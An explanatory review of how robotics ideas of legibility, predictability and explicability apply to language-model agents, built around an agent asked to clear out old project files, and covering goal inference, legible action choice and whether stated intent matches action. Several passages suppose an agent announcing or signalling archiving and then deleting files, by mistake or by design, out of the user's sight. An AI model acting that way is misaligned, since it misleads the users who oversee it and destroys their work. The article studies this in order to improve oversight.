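# Making the intentions of software and language-model agents readable to their users

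## What legibility means in robotics and why software agents raise the same question

In robotics, legibility is how quickly and confidently a person watching a robot can infer its goal from what it has done so far. The idea comes from research on human–robot interaction, where people who share a workspace with a robot have to act on a guess about what it will do in the next few seconds. Programs built on language models now work in browsers, on desktops and in code repositories on behalf of their users. A user watching such a program has to make a similar guess about its goal and whether that goal matches the request.

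### The arm and the two objects

The standard example is a robot arm reaching across a table towards one of two objects that stand side by side. If the target is the object on the right, the most efficient path is nearly straight, but a person watching can't tell at first which object the arm is reaching for. If the arm swings further to the right than it needs to, the person can identify the target early, although the movement is longer.

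A person who already knows the target will expect the straight path, so the wide swing will look odd. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) built their argument in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* on this conflict. They argued that legibility depends on how well an observer can infer the goal from the movement, while predictability depends on the opposite inference, how well an observer who knows the goal can foresee the movement. Earlier writers had often treated legible motion as a by-product of predictable motion. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the two properties can contradict each other, and they concluded that robots working alongside people must plan their motion differently.

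A third term, explicability, comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal. It means how closely behaviour matches what the observer expected this agent to do on this task. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, a survey of the field, separated the three terms with a robot that crosses a grid of squares and cannot go backwards:

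- With three possible destinations on the grid, a legible route is one whose first move already rules out two of them. A route that keeps all three open until late is illegible, however short it is.
- With one known destination straight ahead, the observer expects the robot to go straight. The robot takes a detour, because its protruding arm might hit the wall. The observer does not know about the arm, so the detour is inexplicable. It is still predictable, since after the first sideways step only one way of finishing remains.
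- With one known destination and several equally short routes, any of the routes is explicable. The observer cannot tell which one is coming until the robot makes a move that excludes the others, so an explicable route can be unpredictable.

Chakraborti and colleagues also noticed that predictability and explicability both assume the observer knows the agent's goal, when the observer may be wrong about it. An agent can behave just as the person expects at every step while pursuing a different goal. This problem matters more for software than for robot arms.

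All three properties depend on the observer as much as on the robot, so a robot that tries to be readable needs an observer model, a set of assumptions about what the person sees, which goals they consider possible and how they reason from actions to goals. This is fairly easy for a robot arm, because people expect short paths, but harder for tasks made up of separate steps. As Chakraborti and colleagues put it, people can have vastly different expectations of how a task should go, and a model learned from a crowd may fit an individual badly. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that legible planning needs a "second order theory of mind", meaning that the planner has to judge its own plan from the viewpoint of someone whose picture of the planner may be inaccurate.

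Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish two ways an agent can use its observer model. It can behave as the person already expects, or it can change those expectations through informative actions or explicit explanation. The arm's wide swing does the latter by conveying information through movement. Sreedharan and colleagues write "robot" throughout but add that the methods are not limited to agents with bodies, and they give examples of software agents that use them.

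The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed 32 papers and found transparency, explainability, expressivity, understandability, predictability and communicability used for much the same thing. In AI governance, "legibility" has since taken on a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as a principle for AI agents and defines it as the capacity to represent an agent's planning logic, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that users and affected outsiders can understand. A clear account written after the run could satisfy that principle but not the robotics definition, which requires that an observer can infer the agent's goal while it is still acting. The robotics sense is also easier to test,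 because an evaluator can stop the run halfway and ask the person watching what the agent is trying to do.

### Agents that work through a loop

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, clicks or commands, in a loop until a task is done. A computer-use agent works through a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser-based agents and 13 platforms for automating business workflows. To qualify, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment, and cope with under-specified instructions. The last requirement means that filling in what the user left out is part of what makes these products agents.

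Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, shows the loop on a small task. The user types a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program sends this to the model with a list of available tools. Partway through the task, the model returns a sentence saying that it will open the web browser to find one, then a left click at a pair of pixel coordinates, then a request for a screenshot. The program carries out the actions in order and sends back the results, including an image of the new screen. This repeats until the model returns a reply with no further action. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle. In Google's *Computer Use*, an error, a safety block or a decision by the user can also end the loop.

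The robot arm's path performs the task and gradually reveals the goal. A software agent's click reveals almost nothing about the goal to a person who sees only its coordinates, and a little more to someone who can also see the screen, perhaps that the browser is opening. Most of the information about the goal is in the sentence beside the click. That sentence is the agent's stated intent, what it says in words it is about to do, and nothing in the agent's loop ensures that the click matches it.

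Timing also differs. Anthropic describes batches, in which the model returns several actions at once, such as clicking on a field, typing a search and taking a screenshot. A batch can finish too quickly for a person to infer its intent partway through, as they might with a robot's movement. Because a batch can complete a multistep operation within one turn, Anthropic warns developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to check before each action in the batch.

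A robot also has a body, and people have practice reading bodies. Wallkötter and colleagues note that embodied agents can use social cues that other AI systems lack. For instance, a robot can use its gaze to direct attention to a point of confusion. A software agent can only communicate through what its interface displays, usually one or more of these: a plan (a list of intended steps), a trace (the record of plans, reasoning text, actions and screenshots), a live view of the screen the agent is working on, and a final answer.

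Agents vary a good deal in what they show their users. Staufer and colleagues, who worked mostly from public documentation as it stood at the end of 2025, reported that ten of 30 agents gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while another six showed summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls. Five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twenty documented some way to pause or stop the agent, and four that ran autonomously documented none. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no easy way to intervene or steer between sending the request and getting the result, so even a perfectly legible run would have been of little use to the user until it ended.

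Even a full trace can fail to show why an agent acted. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026), an essay on software design, describes agent traces as "detailed but semantically thin". In its example, the log records that an agent sent an email, but the user wants to know whether the agent sent it because the user had endorsed it or because the agent inferred from indirect evidence that the user wanted it sent.

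### "Clear out the old project files"

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out old files" and goes back to other work. "Clear out" could mean compress the files and keep them, move them to another folder or drive, or permanently delete them. "Old" could mean untouched for a year, or belonging to a project that has ended. The user probably had one reading in mind and did not notice the others, but the agent has to choose one.

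In the arm example, the robot has a definite target and the observer does not know which it is. With a software agent, the user wrote the goal down and believes the agent knows it too, but cannot see which reading of it the agent has adopted. The possible goals are the different readings of the user's sentence, and a user who has thought of only one reading is not looking for evidence to tell them apart.

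The agent might list the contents of the project folder, sort the files by date, open a few to see what they are, and select two hundred of them. These steps fit all three readings. A user who expects archiving will find the run explicable and quite predictable so far, even if that expectation is wrong, which is the problem that Chakraborti and colleagues identified. If the agent then creates a folder called "Archive", the user learns the goal before any file has moved, but if it runs a delete command, the user learns the goal only from the action that does the damage.

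That last case has no good counterpart in the arm example, where evidence builds up along the path before the hand arrives. In software, the action that reveals the agent's intent can also be the irreversible step (one whose effects cannot be undone, or only with much more effort than the step itself took). This is why there is interest in making intent readable before the work itself reveals it. Correcting an agent that is about to move files to the wrong folder saves a minute or two, but if the agent is about to delete them, a correction that arrives before the deletion saves the files.

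Explicability can also fail on this task, in the opposite direction. A careful agent might first search the user's other folders for documents that link to the old files, because removing the files would break those links. The user sees the agent searching folders it was never told to touch and stops it. The agent was right to search them, just as the robot with the protruding arm was right to take its detour.

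Older planning systems required users to state goals precisely, as logical conditions in a formal language. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that such languages are exact but less natural for people, while ordinary language is easier to use but reintroduces ambiguity. That ambiguity is likely to remain, because people use agents largely to avoid spelling everything out.

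### What users need to know, and when

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, gave an early statement of the communication problem as a whole. They start from the idea of common ground, which linguists and psychologists use for the knowledge and assumptions that two people in a conversation take themselves to share. They ask what a user and an agent would have to tell each other to reach a working version of it, early enough to correct misconceptions "before irrevocable actions have been taken". Their answer is a list of twelve challenges. Eight concern particular pieces of information, and most of these belong to a particular stage of the run. Applied to the project files, they look like this:

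| Stage | Question from Bansal and colleagues | In the file example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What can the agent do? | Can it delete permanently, or only move files to the bin? |
| Before | What should the agent achieve? | Archive, move or delete? |
| Before | Which preferences should it respect? | Are signed contracts to stay, whatever their age? |
| Before each action | What is the agent about to do? | Which files, and which operation? |
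| During | What is the agent currently doing? | Is it still listing files, or already removing them? |
| During and after | Were there side effects? | Did a shared folder vanish for colleagues? |
| After | Was the goal achieved? | Did it catch all the old files, and only those? |
| After | What should it do differently next time? | Ask before touching anything from the current year? |

The other four challenges arise at every stage: helping the user verify what the agent did, avoiding behaviour that is or looks inconsistent, choosing a level of detail, and deciding which past interactions to take into account.

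One of Bansal and colleagues' scenarios closely resembles the running example. A user sets up an agent to free space on a server by archiving or deleting old data. The agent deletes files that nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents the user had meant to review first. Recovering them is complicated and may be incomplete. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agent should get explicit permission before such an action. In the companion scenario, the agent reports too much. It manages social media accounts and notifies the user of every draft, every scheduling change and every trend in the figures. The user gets dozens of these notices and misses the important one, about a post rescheduled to coincide with a sensitive industry event.

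These scenarios are mostly invented. Bansal and colleagues drew their list from experience in building agents and from earlier literature. They did not measure how often users miss a notice or catch a bad deletion in time, which later experiments examined. The list shows where the robotics terms fit. "What is the agent currently doing?" is close to legibility, at least when the user has to find the answer by watching. "What is the agent about to do?" concerns predictability once the user and the agent agree on the goal. Apparent inconsistency covers failures of explicability. Their example is a shopping agent that buys a seemingly overpriced part because the cheaper one is incompatible.

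The robotics work offers less precedent for the questions about the finished run. Chakraborti and colleagues remark that legibility is mainly useful while a plan is under way, since an observer can often deduce the goal from the final state. This is true of the arm, which ends up holding one of the two objects. But a user who comes back to an empty project folder can't tell from it whether the agent archived the files, moved them or deleted them for good.

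## Choosing actions that reveal the goal

Robotics researchers use probabilities to model how an observer infers a robot's goal from its actions. The robot can then calculate in advance how much each possible movement would reveal to the observer. The same calculation works for software agents, but its assumptions fit them less well, and no study seems to have tried the method with their users.

### The three properties as formulas

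Suppose the user thinks the agent is equally likely to have read "clear out the old project files" as an instruction to archive the files or to delete them. After each action, the user updates these beliefs using Bayes' rule. The user multiplies the belief in each goal by the action's likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if the agent had that goal, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

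Suppose the agent creates a folder called "Archive". For illustration, assume that an agent that was going to archive would do this next with probability 0.6, and an agent that was going to delete would do it with probability 0.05. The user's belief in archiving then rises from 0.5 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.025), or about 0.92. If the agent instead lists the files, a necessary step that is equally likely under either goal, the belief stays at 0.5.

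Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, set out the standard definitions of all three properties side by side. The upright bar means "given":

- Legibility is P(true goal | actions so far). In the example it is 0.92 after the folder appears, if the goal really is to archive.
- Explicability is a distance between the agent's plan and the closest plan that the observer expected, and smaller is better. If the user expects four steps (list, select, create a folder, move) and the agent first searches three other folders, the distance in steps is 3.
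- Predictability is P(rest of the plan | actions so far, observer's model of the agent). A user who now takes archiving for granted might give 0.8 to the agent moving the files next and 0.2 to it compressing them first. If the agent compresses them, its predictability at that point was only 0.2.

The likelihoods usually come from assuming that people expect an agent to be roughly efficient, so that the likelihood of a course of action is proportional to e^(−β × cost). A large β describes an agent that nearly always takes the most efficient route, and β = 0 describes one that acts at random. Dragan and colleagues used a version of this for the robot arm, in which the likelihood depends only on the length of the detour. In the file example, creating the folder is part of the most efficient way to archive but a wasted step if the goal is to delete. If a wasted step adds 1 to the cost and β is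 2.5, creating the folder is about 12 times as likely under archiving, which is the ratio of 0.6 to 0.05.

### Scoring one action at a time

Early methods for legible motion optimised a complete path in advance, which doesn't work for a robot that has to respond to a person from moment to moment. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed a score for single actions. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps to reach it. The robot's movement reveals its guess about the user's goal, since it has no goal of its own. This makes it a closer match for a software agent than the example of the arm and the two objects.

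The score is a log ratio:

log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most confusable rival)

The most confusable rival is the other goal that makes the action most likely. Creating the "Archive" folder scores log(0.6 / 0.05), or about 2.5 in natural logarithms, and listing the files scores 0. A negative score means that the action is more likely under a rival goal. The score also depends on which rivals the user is considering. If the user also considers a third goal, moving the files to another drive, and an agent with that goal would create the folder with probability 0.3, the score for creating it drops to log 2, or about 0.7.

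With only two goals, the scores of successive actions can be added if the actions are independent of each other given the goal. Starting from even odds, two actions that are each twice as likely under archiving as under the other goal make the odds 4 to 1, a belief of 0.8. An agent can therefore make its goal clear through several actions that are each only weak evidence of it.

The robot picks the action with the highest value of λ × legibility + progress, where progress measures how close the action brings the robot to the goal and λ is the weight given to legibility. When λ is 0, it behaves like an ordinary assistive robot.

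The easiest way for a software agent to apply this rule is probably to reorder its steps. An agent that is going to archive files has to list them and create the folder anyway, so creating the folder first reveals the goal earlier without adding a step. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) gives a physical example in which someone building a cabinet can collect all the pieces of the frame before assembling any of them. This shows a partner that the frame comes first and leaves the drawers free. An agent that is going to delete files could first move them into a folder called "To delete". This adds a step, but it shows the goal while the user can still move the files back.

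Liu and colleagues tested their method with 20 people who steered a dot across a screen towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. The program paused each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people answered correctly in 54% of trials, barely better than chance. They were right in 96% of trials with λ at 5 and in 99% with λ at 10. The stronger setting did not improve people's ratings of the collaboration, and some participants found it too assertive.

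In a second study, 15 people controlled a real robot arm, with two small boxes 8 cm apart as targets. Legible assistance reduced their steering effort by 27% but increased the average reach time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The researchers did not stop the real arm to ask what people had understood, so the figures on correct inference come only from the on-screen experiment. Both experiments had only two targets.

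### When a signal is too strange to read

A weakness of the log ratio is that it compares the candidate goals only with one another. Suppose the agent opens an encyclopedia article about archives. This would be very odd in either case, with a likelihood of, say, 0.001 if the goal is to archive and 0.00001 if it is to delete. The ratio is 100 and the score is 4.6, so the article scores as a much better signal than the folder, even though a real user would more likely wonder what had gone wrong.

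Sreedharan and colleagues fixed this by adding to the observer model the hypothesis that the agent has malfunctioned or is doing something the observer has not thought of. This "unknown" hypothesis starts with a low probability and gives every action the same small likelihood. With starting beliefs of 0.45 for archive, 0.45 for delete and 0.10 for unknown, and a likelihood of 0.02 for each action under the unknown hypothesis, the folder still raises belief in archiving to 0.92. The encyclopedia article now lowers belief in archiving to 0.18 and raises belief in unknown to 0.81.

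Explicability is then the total probability the observer assigns to every hypothesis except "unknown", and legibility is the probability assigned to the known hypotheses that share the agent's true goal. An inexplicable action therefore cannot be legible. It could be under the older formulas, because they assumed the observer was certain that the true goal was on the list. Predictability is an average over all the hypotheses, including "unknown", so an observer can still find it easy to predict what the agent will do after an action that is hard to explain.

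Their user study suggests that the repair matters. Participants saw part of a robot's path through an office and had to name its goal. The instructions listed fetching coffee and fetching mail as possible tasks and said the robot might have others. The picture also showed a plant and a rubbish bin that the instructions didn't mention. One group saw a roundabout path that made the mail impossible to reach, which the older formula would count as strong evidence for coffee. Of 30 people, 27 answered that the goal was neither. Another group saw an ordinary path towards the coffee, and 28 of 31 correctly named coffee as the goal. The bin and the plant probably account for some of the wrong answers, since people could take them for destinations, but real offices and computer desktops also contain objects and files unrelated to the task.

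In a smaller experiment, 22 people rated how surprising the same kind of detour was on two maps. They found it slightly more surprising on the map with more routes close to the one they expected (8.2 against 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 10). If this holds for software, an odd route will seem stranger when the agent has many tools than when it has few, because the user can see the alternatives it didn't take.

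All of these formulas describe what the observer believes, which may be false. An agent can create the "Archive" folder and then delete the files, by mistake or by design, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the observer cannot tell such a case from an honest signal. A user who assigns archiving a probability of 0.92 may well stop watching. Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot made a confident but wrong guess, but they note that legible assistance could make such a guess both more noticeable and harder for the user to ignore. A folder called "To delete", for example, would warn a user who never wanted anything deleted.

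### Five conditions, and whether software meets them

The method works only when someone is watching, there are few possible goals, the observer knows what each goal would involve, several routes take similar effort, and the actions are slow enough to follow. A robot arm on a table usually meets all five conditions. Whether a software agent meets them depends partly on the kind of action it takes. A click happens on a screen that the user could have used. A tool call is a request to another program to carry out one named operation, and a shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system.

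| Condition | Clicks | Tool calls | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is watching | Only while the user has the live view open | Only if the interface lists each call and the user reads the list | Only if the user has the terminal in view |
| Few candidate goals | Often, for one short request | Often, for one short request | Often, for one short request |
| Observer knows what each goal requires | Mostly, in familiar applications | Partly, if the names are clear | Only for users who know the commands |
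| Several routes cost about the same | Sometimes | Between calls, rarely within one | Often |
| Slow enough to follow | Usually, except in batches | Between calls, but not within one | Rarely |

Experiments on robots place the person in front of the robot, but people often start a software agent and turn to something else. If nobody watches the run, choosing legible actions doesn't help, and the user needs a report afterwards. Other users watch only part of the time. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) covers an observer who sees each step only with some probability, and in its maze example the most legible route changed with that probability. In the nine planning benchmarks of *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, hiding parts of the plan from the observer had effects that were hard to foresee. In a logistics domain, the most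 legible plan was about 3.1 times as legible as the shortest one when the observer saw everything, but only 1.15 times as legible when 80% of the plan's details were hidden. In a network-intrusion domain, the gain rose from nothing to 16%. A plan chosen for an attentive user may therefore not suit one who glances at the screen now and then.

The number of candidate goals depends on the request, not the kind of action. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) observes that most methods for inferring goals in human–robot work assume a fixed list. No fixed list covers everything a user might ask of a software agent, but once the user has typed a sentence, it usually has only a handful of sensible readings. Goals also have parts. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), language models had to name everything a person wanted in a planning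 problem, including wishes the person had not told the robot. The best model found 88% of the parts in one domain, but a model can find most parts and still get many whole answers wrong, because an answer with one part missing is wrong. For example, a user watching an agent can't tell whether its goal is "archive the old files" or "archive the old files except signed contracts" until it reaches a signed contract.

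A bigger difficulty is that the agent's list of possible goals may not match the user's. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models people faced with an unlimited range of goals as first thinking up a few that the actions suggest, then weighing only those by Bayes' rule. If a user hasn't thought of deletion as a possible goal, its probability is zero and stays zero whatever the likelihood. The agent's actions might surprise this user, but they won't lead the user to the right goal unless they bring deletion to mind, which a folder called "To delete" does more directly than selecting two hundred files, since the selection alone doesn't suggest deletion.

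A user watching a robot arm can easily tell what each goal requires by seeing where the objects are, but with software this depends on the user's skills. Someone who has moved files by hand can follow an agent's clicks as it moves them. Fewer people would know that a "find" command ending in "-delete" removes every file it matches, or that the "tar" archiving program has an option that deletes the original files after packing them.

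The likelihoods in Liu and colleagues' formula describe what a person with a given goal would do, so the formula works only if the agent acts like a person, and even familiar clicks may mislead. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings of people and agents at four levels: single inputs, what each input does in the interface, methods such as "search" or "edit", and goals. Agents resembled people more closely in their methods than in their individual inputs. They also showed fewer of the steps by which people correct themselves, look for help or recover from trouble. A user who asks "what would I be doing if I clicked there?" will therefore do better with a view that groups clicks into methods, but will still see less of the fumbling that shows when a person is lost.

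In principle, experiments can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the observer sees everything and can set up new situations at will, and if the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A user deciding between two possible goals can rely on much weaker assumptions, but an agent that wanders off course for no reason can still act in ways that strongly suggest the wrong one.

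The agent also needs a choice of routes to signal its goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* shows how much longer the more legible routes can be. For each problem, the program generated up to 200 plans for one goal and picked the plan that best distinguished that goal from three others. When length did not count against a plan, the chosen plans were on average 1.5 times as legible as the shortest plan and twice as long. With a mild penalty on length, they were 16% more legible and 36% longer than the shortest plan, and a stronger penalty removed nearly all of the gain in legibility. In a block-stacking domain, the unpenalised plans reached six times the shortest length, partly because the planner could repeat loops of actions that strengthened the signal. The observer in these tests was another program, whereas a person watching an agent create and remove the same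 folder six times would quickly move to the "unknown" hypothesis.

A software agent can reorder its steps or give a folder a clear name with almost no extra effort, so revealing its goal will often take less effort than in those benchmarks. Clicking gives it fewer ways to signal its goal, because the application determines much of the path, and a single tool call may offer no alternative at all. Unlike an arm's wide swing, a signal in software can also have lasting effects. An extra folder stays where it is, and opening a file can change its "last opened" date, which the agent may be sorting by.

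Shell commands do worst on speed. Liu and colleagues' arm took about ten seconds for each reach, so a person had several seconds to notice a wrong guess and push back. A command that deletes two hundred files can finish in a fraction of a second, with no halfway point at which to ask what the user has understood. Clicks are slower, because the agent normally looks at a new screenshot between them. A designer can also choose the slower route. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a desktop agent that drafts an email through visible steps in the mail program instead of a hidden call to the mail service. It takes one action at a time and checks the screen after each. The one-step rule is meant to prevent long, made-up scripts, but it also gives a person visible steps to follow.

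### Evidence from agents without bodies

The closest experiments with software come from Faria and colleagues, who put pairs of simulated agents on a grid. A leader knew the order in which the pair had to collect six items, and a follower had to work it out from the leader's moves. Neither could pick up an item alone. In half the runs the leader took the most efficient route, and in the other half it chose moves that made the next item clear, usually by keeping away from the other items.

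The follower identified the next item sooner when the leader moved legibly. On grids up to 8 by 8, it did so between half a step and one step sooner per item. On grids from 10 by 10 to 20 by 20, the difference was between about 8 and 17 steps, which fits the point about routes, since a larger grid offers more ways to reach each item. The pairs also finished the whole task in fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes and in about the same number on the other two.

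The benefit shrank when the agents had opponents. In a second experiment, two hunters had to corner seven prey that ran away from them. On a 10 by 10 grid, pairs with a legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for pairs without one. On the two larger grids there was no difference, perhaps because the prey regrouped while the leader was signalling. An agent clearing out a folder has no opponents, so the first experiment is more relevant to it, but conditions in both experiments favoured legibility. The followers were programs that, unlike most human users, watched every move, had a complete list of goals, and used Bayesian inference much like the kind the leader's moves were designed for.

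No published user study appears to have tested a web, desktop or coding agent that chooses its actions for their legibility. Research on computer-use agents has focused on what the agent tells the user alongside its actions. *Sidekick* (2026), for example, designs communication for people who do other work while an agent runs, but does not change how the agent chooses its clicks. A direct test would not be hard to set up. Experimenters could give two versions of an agent the same ambiguous task, with one working in the usual order and the other taking the revealing steps first, then pause both at the same point and ask users what the agent was about to do, much as Liu and colleagues did. Until someone runs this test, the case for legible clicks and commands rests on work with robots and simulations. Agents can also state their intentions in words, which is easier, so a legible action would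 have to add to what users learn from the statement.

### Language models as stand-ins for the user

To apply these formulas, an agent would need an observer model. Distance doesn't predict what a user expects when an agent tidies a folder, so a language model is the obvious substitute. Given the actions so far, it can either infer the likely goal or predict what a human observer would conclude.

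*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models identify an agent's goal from its actions. Each prompt contained the rules of a planning problem, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some or all of the agent's actions in order. The model had to give every goal a probability, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied. For comparison, the researchers ran an older method that counts "landmarks", the steps that any plan for a given goal must include.

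| Method | Correct with 10% of the actions | Correct with all the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

GPT-OSS's lead with few actions is partly an effect of the scoring, since on average it rated almost five goals as tied for most likely. GPT-4o's result matters more here. Its accuracy did not improve with ten times the evidence, so its answers came from what goals usually look like and hardly at all from what the agent did. Such a stand-in would be useless for choosing legible actions, because its estimate of the goal would hardly change whichever action the agent chose. However, the prompt asked for the probabilities before any reasoning, and Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the reverse order would help.

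Those were block-stacking and delivery problems. In *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Efros and colleagues (2024) proposed the task of describing a person's goal from a recording of their actions on a website or an Android phone. There is no list of candidate goals to choose from, so they also devised a way to judge whether two descriptions amount to the same goal. People set the recorded tasks, and using this approach to judge how readable an agent's clicks are would be a further step.

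Predicting what a human observer would conclude is harder than naming the goal, because the observer may have seen less than the model has. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote 20 short descriptions of a robot's behaviour and asked whether a person watching would find the behaviour legible, explicable, predictable or deliberately obscure. On the plain descriptions, GPT-4's answers closely matched those of 100 human participants. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the human could not see the robot, and a new option, "Can't say", GPT-4 got about one of the 20 right.

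The scoring was a little strict, because "No" is a defensible answer to whether an invisible robot is legible. When 20 people judged a blurred video of a real robot, a quarter of them answered "No" instead of "Can't say". The failure is still serious for this purpose, because a stand-in that overlooks whether the user can see the agent will approve a carefully legible sequence of clicks even when the user is in another window.

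Models have improved since. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason before they answer cope better when someone rewords or alters a test of what a story character believes. They attribute this to models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of social reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that many earlier errors on altered tests came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, such as what a person can see through a transparent bag, rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. If so, GPT-4's mistake might be fairly easy to fix. But these tests use short stories, and judging how an agent's behaviour looks to a user is a different task.

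Two other findings are reasons not to rely on a simulated user. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models match people on static tests of this kind, but that their use of someone's beliefs in planning actions is brittle and often needs an explicit prompt. It would therefore help if the agent told the simulated user explicitly which window the real user has open and which steps have appeared there. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed simulations of people in social, economic, policy and psychological research and found significant gaps between simulated and real behaviour. A developer could use a model to discard actions that are obviously unreadable, but would need real users to find out whether the remaining ones are clear.

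## Saying what the agent intends and whether the words match the actions

An agent that is going to archive old project files can hint at this by creating an "Archive" folder early. It can also write "I'm going to move the old project files to an archive folder", which tells the user more than the folder does. But the agent produces the sentence and the file operations separately, so the sentence can be wrong.

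### Announcements compared with revealing actions

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to tell people about such things as an upcoming turn, a fault or a blocked path. In one version, the robot used only a strip of coloured lights on its base. In the other, a small humanoid robot on top of the base spoke, pointed and turned its head. The participants were 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors to a museum in Munich.

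The lights signaled a left turn by sweeping yellow along the strip like a car's indicator, while the humanoid pointed and said "Turning left." With speech and gestures, 77% of people understood that the robot was about to turn, compared with 33% for the lights. When the robot asked for attention, the figures were 85% and 39%.

The lights worked better for faults, since most people already take a pulsing red light to mean that something is wrong. For a general error, 77% understood the light and 91% understood the speech and gestures. When an obstacle blocked the robot's path, 77% read the red light as an error, compared with 54% for speech and gestures and 28% for gestures alone. Some of that difference may come from the answer options, which included "tried to get attention", a fair description of a robot asking someone to clear its path. Even so, a fixed signal seems to suit a few familiar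 states, such as "stopped", while words suit messages with a detail, such as a direction or a folder name.

People understood both versions much less well in the museum, where they answered 35% of questions correctly, than online, where they answered 65% correctly. The researchers suspect that noise, distractions and awkward viewing angles caused the difference. A user with several other windows open is probably more like the museum visitor than the person watching a video.

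Schreiter and colleagues did not compare announcements with revealing movements like the robot arm's wide swing. A researcher with a remote control also triggered every message, so the study can't show how people cope with a robot that announces one thing and does another. For a software agent, the two ways of showing intent compare roughly like this:

| | Stated intent | Revealing actions |
|---|---|---|
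| Cost | One more sentence to generate | Nothing if the agent only reorders its steps, otherwise extra steps that may leave lasting changes |
| Precision | Can name the goal, the files and the exceptions | Helps the user choose between goals they have already thought of |
| Reading effort | Low for one sentence, high for hundreds | Low for familiar clicks, high for shell commands |
| Reason to believe it | The agent's earlier statements turned out to be true | The action would make little sense if the agent had another goal |

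Precision is the biggest advantage of words. If an agent asked to "clear out" some files writes "I'm going to delete these files permanently", a user who never thought "clear out" could mean deletion learns this at once. The agent can also state an exception in advance, such as that it will leave signed contracts where they are, so the user doesn't have to wait until it reaches one to find out.

An agent can state the same intention whatever it does next. A file that has arrived in the archive is stronger evidence of what the agent intends than its statement, because the agent has already done part of the job.

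### Three links between the model and the action

An agent that reasons before it acts usually produces some reasoning text, then a stated decision, then an action. All of these come from a computation inside the model that the user can't see. The chain can break at any of its three links:

| Link | A break in the file example | Where the user could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| From the computation to the reasoning text | The text says the agent chose the files by date, but their names settled the choice | Nowhere on the screen |
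| From the reasoning to the stated decision | The reasoning notes that signed contracts must stay, but the decision is to archive everything | In the text, by comparing the reasoning with the decision |
| From the stated decision to the action | The agent announces that it will archive the files, then runs a command that deletes them | In the command or its effects |

A user who reads only announcements depends most directly on the last of these links, which also has the most encouraging evidence.

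### From the stated decision to the action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied language models playing Texas Hold'em, a form of poker. Poker is useful here because a simple rule gives a reference action for every decision. The rule compares the player's estimated chance of winning the hand with the "pot odds", the amount needed to stay in divided by the pot including that amount. The player should fold if the chance is lower than the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 higher, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet.

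Wang first looked for mismatches between decisions and actions with a simple text search, which scanned the model's free-text answer for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the decision. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its decision 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0% of the time. But the search found no decision in about half of Haiku's answers and a quarter of Gemini's.

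The prompt also told the models to write their decision on a separate line labeled "DECISION". When Wang compared that line with the action, the mismatch fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Gemini. For a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, it was 1.4%, although only 62% of its answers contained the line. Most of the apparent mismatch had come from the search, which often picked out the wrong option because the models mentioned several while weighing them, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

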